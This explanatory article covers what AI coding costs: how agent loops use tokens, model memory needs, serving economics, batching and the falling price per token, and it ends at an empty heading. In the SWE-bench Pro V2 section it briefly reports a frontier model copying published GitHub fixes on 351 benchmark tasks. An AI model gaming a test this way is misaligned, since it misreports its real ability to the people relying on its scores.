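# The cost of AI coding: frontier models compared with small and local models

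## How a coding assistant uses a model, and who can run one

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write, change or explain software. The model only takes in text and generates a continuation, piece by piece. Ordinary software around the model does the rest, such as opening files and running tests. Programmers can rent the most capable models, known as frontier models, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They can also rent weaker models for less, or download a published model and run it themselves. These choices differ widely in cost, which can mean a price per unit of text, a monthly fee, a graphics card, an electricity bill, or the hours someone spends repairing bad code.

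How much work the model does depends on how the programmer uses it. With autocomplete, the editor sends the code around the cursor to the model and shows the line or two that come back. A chat question also takes one exchange, usually a longer one, in which the programmer pastes in some code, reads the answer and makes the change by hand. A coding agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, reading files, editing code and running tests until the task is done. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a shift from autocomplete to agents, which often need dozens of model calls for one task.

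### One bug fix, round by round

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in its username check. The check used a text pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so a username with a stray line break at the end got through. The fix swaps the dollar sign for a symbol that matches only at the very end of the text. An agent working on that bug report would go through something like this:

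1. The agent assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools it can run, a few facts about the machine and the bug report, and sends it to the model.
2. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the agent to run something. Here it might be a search for the name of the username check. The agent runs the search and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
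3. The agent sends the longer prompt. This time the model outputs a request to open the file that the search found, and the agent adds the file's contents.
4. The model outputs an edit, and the agent applies it.
5. The model outputs a request to run the tests. If one fails, the error message goes into the prompt and the next round produces another edit.
6. Eventually the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call in it, and the loop stops.

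*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this cycle works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the whole conversation with every call, partly so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store anything between calls. The total amount of text it sends therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

Models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. In an invented but plausible example, the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each round adds 2,000. By the twentieth round the prompt has reached 48,000 tokens, but the model has received 580,000 input tokens in total because the early part of the conversation was sent twenty times. After forty rounds the total is 1.96 million, more than three times as much for twice the rounds. The output tokens, which the model generates, are a small fraction of this. Providers charge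 different rates for input and output tokens, and prompt caching (keeping the processed form of text the model has already processed) greatly reduces the cost of the repetition.

The conversation cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. Researchers who test agents also set limits. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, stopped each run after 250 steps or two hours, where a step is one model action and the tool's response.

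The agent program is separate from the model, and it also affects the cost. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Kimi K3 on the same 642 programming tasks with different agents. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with an agent called Pi and 2.6 million with one called mini-swe-agent, at nearly the same success rate. Another open model, GLM-5.3, used about 3.5 million whichever agent ran it.

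### Parameters and memory

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that training has set and that determine its output. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion of them. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold these numbers in fast memory, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). The arithmetic is simple:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

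A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, more than any gaming card holds. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, at some loss of precision. At 4 bits, the same model needs 13.5 GB.

That figure is a minimum. Files sold as "4-bit" usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision and include extra numbers for scaling the rest. The Qwen3.8-27B download on Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, is 18 GB. The machine also needs room for the KV cache, the intermediate results the model keeps for every token in the conversation. Pinggy's *Best Open Source LLMs for Coding to Self-Host in 2026* (2026) puts this at 64 kilobytes per token for Qwen3.8-27B, or 4.3 GB for a conversation of 64,000 tokens. The total is then about 22 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card. Nanbeige4.3-33B, a Chinese model with a file of nearly the same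 size, does not fit because the way its layers work means it needs 14 GB of cache for the same conversation. Pinggy calculated these figures from file sizes and published specifications without running the models, so they are better for ruling a machine out than for showing that it will run a model well.

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token. Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models instead. They divide much of the network into blocks called experts, and use only a few of them for any one token. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 256 experts in each such layer and uses eight of them per token, plus one that is always on, according to APXML's *GLM-5.2*. Of its 753 billion parameters, only about 40 billion are active for a given token. (Z.ai's own total is 744 billion; as SemiAnalysis explains,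 753 billion is the count in the published files.)

The number of active parameters determines how much calculation each token takes. Having few of them does little to reduce the memory a model needs, because the next token may use different experts and the machine has to keep every expert loaded. A model with few active parameters can therefore run quickly and still be far too large for a desktop computer.

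### Small, local and open-weight

"Small" refers to a model's number of parameters, "local" to whose hardware it runs on, and "open-weight" to whether its maker has published the parameters for others to download. People often use the three terms interchangeably.

GLM-5.2 has open weights, so a company can run it locally, but it is far from small. Even at roughly 4 bits per weight, its files take up about 465 GB, and it would take twenty gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each just to hold them. Peng and colleagues, who work at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, ran it on four of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs for a month of ordinary development on an internal platform. Someone who says that a local model now does most of their coding could therefore mean a model like GLM-5.2 or one that runs on a laptop.

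A small open model doesn't have to run locally. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, announced a hosted version of Qwen3.8-27B alongside the download. The sizes of closed models are mostly unknown. Peng and colleagues list the parameter counts of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 as "proprietary", so a cheap closed model may or may not be small. Some models with open weights also have restrictions on their use. Qwen3.8-27B has a permissive licence, but the licence of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash covers only non-commercial use by default, and Moonshot AI requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

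The upper size limit for a "small" model is a convention. Zhou and colleagues set it at 40 billion total parameters because models below that size are likely to fit on a single GPU, and they describe it as a practical cutoff, not a threshold of ability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, also uses 40 billion as the limit for its "small" class. Some models are hard to classify this way. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active, and *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of lightweight coding agents, uses it partly because it runs on one data-centre GPU.

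### Ways to get a model's help

The most direct route is metered access, in which the provider runs the model and charges by the token. Companies usually build closed models into their own tools this way. In late 2026 the top of the range includes Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Opus models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series and Google's Gemini. Below them are cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several code repositories, tested both of these cheaper models with a spending cap of $10 per run.

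Many individual programmers instead pay a fixed monthly fee for a subscription, which gives them much the same models through Codex or Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, up to a usage limit. How good a deal this is depends on the limit, which the provider can change. The machine-learning writer Raschka reports in *Using Local Coding Agents* that the limits in 2026 were generous enough, especially for Codex, that he had not needed to worry about costs.

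Because the weights of open-weight models are public, companies other than the maker can host them, subject to the licence, and sell access by the token or by subscription. Ollama hosts models that are too large for its users' own machines, and it offers GLM-5.3-Flash only this way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro are other current examples. For the programmer, this works just like renting a closed model, and the code is still sent to outside servers.

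A company that wants to keep its code in-house can run an open model on its own servers. It then pays for hardware and staff whether or not anyone is using the model. GLM-5.3-Flash, stored at 4 bits per weight, can run on four 80 GB data-centre GPUs. GLM-5.3, which succeeds GLM-5.2 and has the same underlying model, needs about eight larger GPUs in the form Z.ai publishes.

The last option is a personal machine. Raschka ran Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a slightly older model with about 3 billion active parameters, on a Mac Mini at around 40 tokens per second, which he considers fast enough for agent work. He says the advantages include fixed costs, privacy, offline use and protection from unwanted model changes, but he still does most of his work with Codex and Claude Code. Georgi Gerganov, who created the llama.cpp software that many local setups rely on, said in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted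 that he used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for "small mundane tasks".

The table lists open-weight models that were current in November 2026, with the hardware Pinggy suggests for each. Only the first three are small, though someone with the right hardware could run any of them locally.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Size of weights | Suggested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 18 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |
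| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 3.4 billion | 17.6 GB | 32 GB graphics card or Mac |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 18.6 GB | 32 GB graphics card or Mac |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, plus a 51-billion lookup table | 6 billion | 56 GB in memory, 38 GB on disk | 128 GB Mac |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 157–200 GB | Three or four 80 GB data-centre GPUs |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | Eight Nvidia B300 data-centre GPUs |

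### What SWE-bench tests

Whether a cheaper model is worth using depends on how often its code works, which is usually measured with a family of benchmarks called SWE-bench. The original, from 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real issue, a bug report or request filed on the code-sharing site GitHub that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check the change. Some fail on the old code and should pass after the change, while others already passed and should still pass. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and a model's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

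SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset from 2024. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Most are small jobs. Zhou and colleagues report official estimates that an engineer who knows the code would need under 15 minutes for 194 tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for 261, and more than an hour for 45.

By early 2026 the benchmark was no longer much use for comparing the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes this to flawed tasks and memorisation. The company audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name that the issue never mentioned. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of both the issue and the fix for the Django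 username bug, one of the 500 tasks, from the task's ID alone.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built to be harder. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the solutions often involve several files. Scale AI also kept a set of tasks from private commercial code, which models could not have seen in training. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 resolved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones.

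Pro soon proved unreliable too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use Pro. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a second version. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. They also cut off the agents' internet access, because one frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks.

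The best systems resolve about 99% of the repaired set, so it is no longer useful for ranking them. It still separates them from cheaper models, especially on a "Hard" group of 51 tasks, and that comparison is more useful for questions of cost. Most model makers still quote results on the old 731 tasks, which are not comparable with results on the new 642.

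## What it costs to produce a token

The cost to serve is what the operator of the hardware spends to produce a token. A provider can charge well above this cost, or below it while trying to win customers. Someone who runs a model at home pays no price per token but still has a cost to serve, because they had to buy the graphics card.

A machine costs about the same per hour whether it produces a thousand tokens or a million, so the calculation is mostly division:

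cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × hourly hardware cost ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)

The hourly cost is the machine's purchase price divided by the hours in its life. A full estimate also includes electricity and upkeep. Tokens per second is the rate while the machine is working, and utilisation is the share of time it is working. The rate is the hardest of these to estimate, because one data-centre GPU might produce a hundred tokens per second or several thousand, depending largely on how many people it serves at once.

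### Prefill and decode

A model handles each request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode it generates the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill and decode require about the same arithmetic per token, one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. For a dense model with 27 billion parameters, that is 54 billion operations. The phases differ in how often the GPU has to load the parameters from its memory into its arithmetic units. In prefill, it loads them once for all the tokens in the prompt, but in decode it has to load all the active parameters again for each new token.

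On Nvidia's H100, an older data-centre GPU, reading the model from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic for one token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the H100's ideal speed as 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read memory, as 3.3 terabytes per second. At 16 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model is 54 GB, so reading it takes 16 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time during decode. For the same reason, a prompt of 300 tokens takes hardly longer to process than a prompt of one.

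Engineers call prefill compute-bound and decode memory-bound. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that current GPUs are inefficient at decode because nobody has designed one solely for running language models. Training a model is much more like prefill than decode.

The same imbalance makes input tokens cheaper than output tokens. Erdil estimates that a provider running Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, uses about 17% of the H100's arithmetic capacity during decode and probably 50% or more during prefill. Input would then cost about a third as much as output.

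Large providers often process prompts and generate output on separate machines, each set up for its own kind of work. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal computer, explains that such computers usually have to do both on the same chip. They generate no output while working through a long prompt.

### The KV cache

The model's attention mechanism also compares each new token with intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token before it. These results don't change as the conversation goes on, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every token it generated.

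For a model with ordinary attention, the size is easy to work out:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A model's design can affect the size of the cache more than its number of parameters does. Erdil puts the cache at about 360 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, and about 60 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, which is several times larger but stores the keys and values in compressed form.

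The cache takes up memory and also takes time to read. With 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2's cache is 36 GB, and the chip has to read all of it for each new token. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens at a rental price of $2 per hour for an H100.

Coding agents routinely have conversations of that length. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes 393 recorded Claude Code sessions in which the median request had 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Most of the input was also in the previous request, so the server can reuse its cache. In an illustrative request from late in a session, the model reuses 234,900 tokens from the cache, prefills 1,600 new ones, and generates 390.

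Reuse works only while the server still has the cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed these sessions on servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A server with Nvidia's B200 GPUs had room for about 22 million tokens of cache, and one with B300s had room for 43 million. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's parameters take up the same space on both servers, so all the extra memory goes to cache. With 384 sessions running at once, the B300 server found 91% of the reusable text in GPU memory. With 196 sessions, the B200 server found 73% there and fetched nearly 20% from slower memory elsewhere in the machine.

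### The speed limit for one user

Since the chip must read every active parameter to produce a token, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on how fast one user can get an answer:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory and reads up to 1.8 terabytes per second, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026). A dense model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the card has to read all of it for each token, which limits it to 133 tokens per second. With a model that has 3 billion active parameters, the card reads only 1.5 GB per token, so the limit is 1,200 tokens per second.

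Real speeds are lower than these ceilings. In *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, Hessling measured an average of 52 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, and 55 in a separate set of runs. The model file used roughly 5 bits per parameter and took up 19 GB, which put the ceiling at 95 tokens per second. The card reached a little more than half of that. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) gives 214 tokens per second on the same card, less than a fifth of the 4-bit ceiling. The formula predicts that the sparse model will be nine times as fast as the dense one, but in practice it is about four times as fast.

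Reading the cache accounts for some of the shortfall, and fixed delays account for more, especially in sparse models. A GPU produces each token by running many small programs one after another, and each program takes a moment to start and finish. These delays hardly matter when reading the parameters takes ten milliseconds, but they make up most of the total time when it takes less than one.

Expensive hardware has the same problem. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate a ceiling of 3,047 tokens per second for GLM-5 at 4 bits on a server with eight B200s. The best result with conventional software was 256. TileRT, which runs the whole of decode as one continuous process, reached 494 on such a server at 8 bits, where the ceiling is half as high. But it can serve only one request at a time, which makes it a very expensive way to use eight data-centre GPUs.

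### Batching

Suppose ten people are waiting for their next token from the same dense model. The chip can read the parameters once and use each of them ten times, for ten separate conversations. This is batching, and it is the main reason that a large provider can produce tokens so cheaply. Erdil's simplest version of the calculation, which ignores the cache, is:

time per step = whichever is larger of
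(bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second)

Each step produces one token per user, so the cost per token is the cost of the step divided by the batch size. As long as reading from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, an extra user adds almost nothing to the cost of the step. On the H100, the two take equal time at a batch size of about 300. Beyond that, a larger batch makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

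In *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, also arrives at a figure of around 300 for most GPUs. For a mixture-of-experts model, he multiplies it by the ratio of total to active parameters, because the GPU must read all the parameters from memory for a large batch but uses only a few of them to compute each token. A model with eight times as many total as active parameters needs a batch of about 2,400, and Pope suggests doubling or tripling that because real hardware falls short of its specifications. He says the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching.

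Batching adds little delay because, as Pope describes it, the system starts a new batch about every 20 milliseconds, full or not. At that pace, a batch size of 2,000 produces about 128,000 tokens per second, which he estimates is a thousandth of Gemini's worldwide traffic. A provider far smaller than Google can therefore fill its batches, but one programmer running one agent can't.

Sources disagree about whether the necessary batch is growing. Ma and Patterson say that chips' arithmetic has improved much faster than their memory bandwidth, by 80-fold against 17-fold for Nvidia GPUs between 2012 and 2022. Pope says the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has been fairly stable over the last three generations. They are counting different things, since Ma and Patterson's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and language models use much lower precision. If the gap widens, providers with a lot of traffic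 will benefit most, because they can fill the larger batches.

### What keeps batches small

Long conversations rarely allow a batch of 300. On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, the 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes up 27 GB, which leaves 53 GB for cache. A 64,000-token conversation with Qwen3.8-27B needs 4.3 GB of cache, so the GPU can serve 12 users with conversations of that length at once.

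The chip now has to read about 79 GB at each step, which takes 24 milliseconds. The 12 users together get about 500 tokens per second, at $1.10 per million output tokens if the GPU rents for $2 an hour. One user alone would get 105 tokens per second at $5.30 per million. Serving 12 users together makes each token only about five times cheaper because they share the parameters but each has a separate cache.

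These are ideal figures, but real systems run into the same limit. *FlashAccel* (2026), a proposal for chips with much more memory, reports that one H100 running the full Qwen3-32B can handle a batch of fewer than eight requests. vLLM (2026), which develops a widely used serving program, tested Qwen3.5 with up to 5,120 requests at once and stopped there because the eight GPUs handling decode were running out of memory for the cache.

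A bigger batch doesn't reduce how much cache must be read for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that bandwidth limits attention during decode at any batch size. Erdil agrees for most of the open models he examined, but not for DeepSeek-V3, whose compressed cache requires less reading and more arithmetic. For that model, arithmetic can become the limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

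Mixture-of-experts models have a further difficulty, because different users' tokens need different experts. If every token's choice is random and independent, Erdil's formula gives the share of GLM-5.2's experts that a batch of b tokens needs, at 8 out of 256 per token:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^b

A batch of one token needs 3% of the experts, a batch of eight needs 22%, 32 need 64% and 100 need 96%. Eight users therefore cause about seven times as much reading of experts as one user, so sharing saves very little there. It saves more on the rest of the model, which every token uses. With a dense model, adding a second user halves the parameter reading per user. A sparse model therefore suits one person with enough memory, or a provider with thousands of users, but a small team sharing a server gains less from batching.

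The remaining limit on batch size is how long users will wait, since bigger batches slow down each user's answer. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's total throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Each token therefore took about 30 times as much GPU time.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows this trade-off in dollars, using the recorded coding sessions and the hourly cost of chips to a very large company that owns them. The GB300 NVL72 in the table is a rack of 72 GPUs with fast connections between them.

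| Speed for each user | B300: cost per million tokens | B300: agents at once | GB300 NVL72: cost per million tokens | GB300 NVL72: agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tokens per second | $0.037 | About 12 | $0.009 | About 530 |
| 111 tokens per second | $0.073 | About 7 | $0.028 | About 172 |
| 151 tokens per second | $0.121 | About 2 | $0.179 | About 1 |

Roughly doubling the speed more than triples the cost on the B300. The two systems are harder to compare because when a system splits prefill and decode between machines, SemiAnalysis divides by only one group of chips, which makes that system look cheaper than it is.

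### The formula with numbers in it

If a graphics card costs $4,000 and lasts three years, or 26,280 hours, it costs about $0.15 an hour. Actual card prices are volatile. At 50 tokens per second, close to what Hessling measured for the dense model, the card can produce 180,000 tokens an hour. If it runs constantly, the cost of the card comes to about $0.85 per million tokens.

Hardly anyone's personal card runs all day and night. At 5% utilisation, which is 72 minutes of generation a day, a million tokens cost $17, because the owner's $4,000 is spread over a twentieth as many tokens as continuous use would produce.

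The table compares this with a busy data-centre server. Its last row uses Erdil's estimate for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits on seven H100s, with 136 users each getting 107 tokens per second. All costs are per million output tokens.

| Set-up | Hourly cost | Tokens per second | At 100% utilisation | At 50% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer card, dense 27-billion model, one user | $0.15 | 50 | $0.85 | $1.69 | $17 |
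| Consumer card, 3 billion active parameters, one user | $0.15 | 214 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $3.95 |
| Seven rented H100s, dense 70-billion model, 136 users | $14 | 14,552 | $0.27 | $0.53 | $5.34 |

If the card and the server both ran non-stop, the server's tokens would cost about a third as much as those from the dense model on the card, even though the server's model is more than twice the size. With the card at 5% utilization and the server at 50%, the card's tokens would cost about 32 times as much as the server's, mostly because the card sits idle.

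The comparison slightly favors the card. The $0.15 leaves out electricity and the rest of the computer, while a rental price includes them. The card also produces no output tokens while it processes prompts. On the other hand, Erdil's figure comes from a theoretical model and assumes short conversations, and the long conversations typical of agents would raise the server's costs.

A consumer card can produce tokens very cheaply if enough people share it. Knoop and Holtmann put the full cost of running models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on such cards at about $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens, including hardware and electricity. They tested 4 to 256 requests at a time, and the card they priced at $2,000 cost half as much as the one assumed here. Their break-even case involves 30 million tokens a day. A small company with a steady stream of requests might reach that volume, but the card in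 the example, running nonstop for one user, could produce only about a seventh of it.

Measured figures from large servers can look lower still, but they often aren't directly comparable. vLLM reached 25,000 tokens per second per GPU running Qwen3.5 on Nvidia's GB200. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning one of these GPUs at $1.86 an hour, which works out to $0.02 per million tokens. The token count includes input tokens, which are much cheaper to process.

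The distinction matters even more for coding agents, since nearly all their tokens are input and most of those come from the cache. In Quilici and colleagues' DeepSeek V4 Pro tests, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the median output was 413. At the B300's $0.037 per million tokens, a request of that size costs about a third of a cent. Dividing the same cost by the output tokens alone gives nearly $8 per million, so a cost "per million tokens" is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens are counted.

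### Getting more tokens from the same hardware

Speculative decoding produces more tokens each time the large model is read from memory. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token. The sampling method keeps the text statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone.

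If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, and the small one drafts γ of them, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as:

(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four drafted tokens, each pass through the large model yields an average of 2.95 tokens. If drafting each token takes a tenth as long as a pass through the large model, the user gets text about 2.1 times as fast. Erdil's fuller model also predicts that Llama 3.1 405B would run twice as fast, at a slightly higher cost per token.

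The extra checking in speculative decoding uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so the speedup should be greatest for a single user, such as someone running a model at home, and shrink as the batch fills up. Getting the software to work can be difficult, though. Hessling hoped speculative decoding would reach 85 to 120 tokens per second on the RTX 5090, but ran into a different obstacle with every method and settled for 52 without it.

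Quantisation raises the maximum speed for one user and frees memory for more cache. Chips that can calculate directly at low precision also do the arithmetic faster. Erdil estimates that the cost of running Llama 3 70B falls from $0.70 per million output tokens at 16 bits to $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits, while the number of H100s falls from 13 to 7 to 4. Knoop and Holtmann measured a smaller gain on consumer cards, where Nvidia's 4-bit format gave 1.6 times the throughput of 16 bits, although the parameters took up roughly a quarter of the space. Quality fell by 2 to 4%.

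For a single user, a sparse model does less arithmetic and reads less data from memory per token. This is why the model with 3 billion active parameters costs less than a quarter as much per token as the dense one in the table. The owner still has to buy enough memory to hold all the parameters.

Serving software also keeps improving. *Agentic inference costs*, a November 2026 comparison by SemiAnalysis, found that running GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 for coding agents on B200s cost $0.029 per million tokens, down 53% since early October. On AMD's MI355X, the cost rose by 7% over a similar period. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting firm, expects better chips, infrastructure and model design to help cut providers' costs for a trillion-parameter model by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. People who already own a graphics card can also benefit from better models and software, but they can't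 spread the card's cost over other people's requests unless they share it.

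## What users are charged per token, and how fast it falls

Someone who rents a model pays a price per token that the provider sets, and this price can move quite differently from the cost to serve. People measure it in three ways:

- The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a science test.
- The flagship list price is what a provider charges for its best current model.
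- The average price paid is customers' total spending divided by the tokens they used. It falls when providers cut prices, and also when customers switch to cheaper models.

Articles about "the price of AI" may refer to any of these. In 2026 these prices didn't all move in the same direction. OpenAI's flagship model cost more than three times as much per token at the end of the year as at the start, while the average price that American businesses paid fell by two-fifths between March and September.

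### The price of a fixed level of performance

The best-known study of the fixed-capability price comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. For each of six benchmarks, it used a well-known model's score as a threshold. It then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before it. Finally, it fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. Each price is an average of the input and output token prices, weighted three to one towards input.

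GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens by this measure when it came out in March 2023. A year later Claude 3 Haiku matched its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for $0.50. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, scored much higher for $0.12. On the fitted line, the price of matching GPT-4's score falls 40-fold a year.

Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The highest rates need careful interpretation. Epoch AI's 900-fold figure, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on only four models released within seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 across those models, or about 60-fold, and would fall 900-fold only if the same pace continued for a full year.

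One of the six benchmarks, HumanEval, tests coding, and the price of reaching a given score on it fell at some of the slower rates. Based on Epoch AI's fitted prices, the price of matching GPT-4's HumanEval score fell by a factor of about 36 per year, and the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by a factor of about nine. HumanEval problems require only short, self-contained functions, which is very different from having an agent repair a large codebase.

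Prices fell fastest late in the data, which end in March 2025. Using only models released from January 2024 onwards raises the median fall from 50-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI warned that these rates might not last, and that developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks. It also left out reasoning models because their price per token is misleading. These models generate long working before they answer, so they use many more tokens.

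Studies that count all the tokens tend to find slower declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the cost of running entire benchmarks, including ones for software engineering. They also found that the cost of any fixed level of performance fell rapidly, but much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work by Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of obtaining one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 problem set but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, a harder maths competition. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises a later Epoch AI article. For someone planning a budget, a yearly fall of 5-fold to 10-fold is a safer assumption than 50-fold, but it applies only to work that last year's models could already do.

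### Why prices within a tier fall more slowly

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the price per million input tokens fell about 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about 4-fold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far more capable than GPT-3, so the fall for a fixed level of performance would be larger.

Du then divides the market into three tiers by price and fits an exponential curve to each. The paper gives the results as half-lives, the time a price takes to halve, which convert to yearly factors as follows:

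yearly factor = 2^(1 ÷ half-life in years)

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Fall per year | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold | 3% |

These rates are far below Epoch AI's because Du doesn't hold performance constant. When Phi 4 beat GPT-4's science score at 1/300 of the price, Epoch AI counted that as a 300-fold fall. In Du's data, Phi 4 would just add a cheap model to the economy tier and leave flagship prices unchanged. Most of the gain to customers comes from the improving quality of models in each tier. Du's curves also include the full range of models in a tier, while Epoch AI's lines follow only the cheapest model at each date.

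Du's sorting into tiers isn't entirely consistent. Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship but also uses its $30 input price as the start of a typical mid-tier decline, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at $10, GPT-4o at $5 and GPT-4.1 at $2. The economy and mid-tier curves explain less than a third of the variation in prices, so 1.9 and 1.6 are rough figures.

Flagship prices show no real trend. Exponential decay explains only 3% of their variation, and Du concludes that it doesn't describe them at all. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which on average cost 31.5 times as much per token as other models. That average comes from four quarters with ratios of 83, 19, 0.5 and 23, so the premium isn't stable. In the quarter with a ratio of 0.5, DeepSeek had released its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15.

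### What the newest models cost

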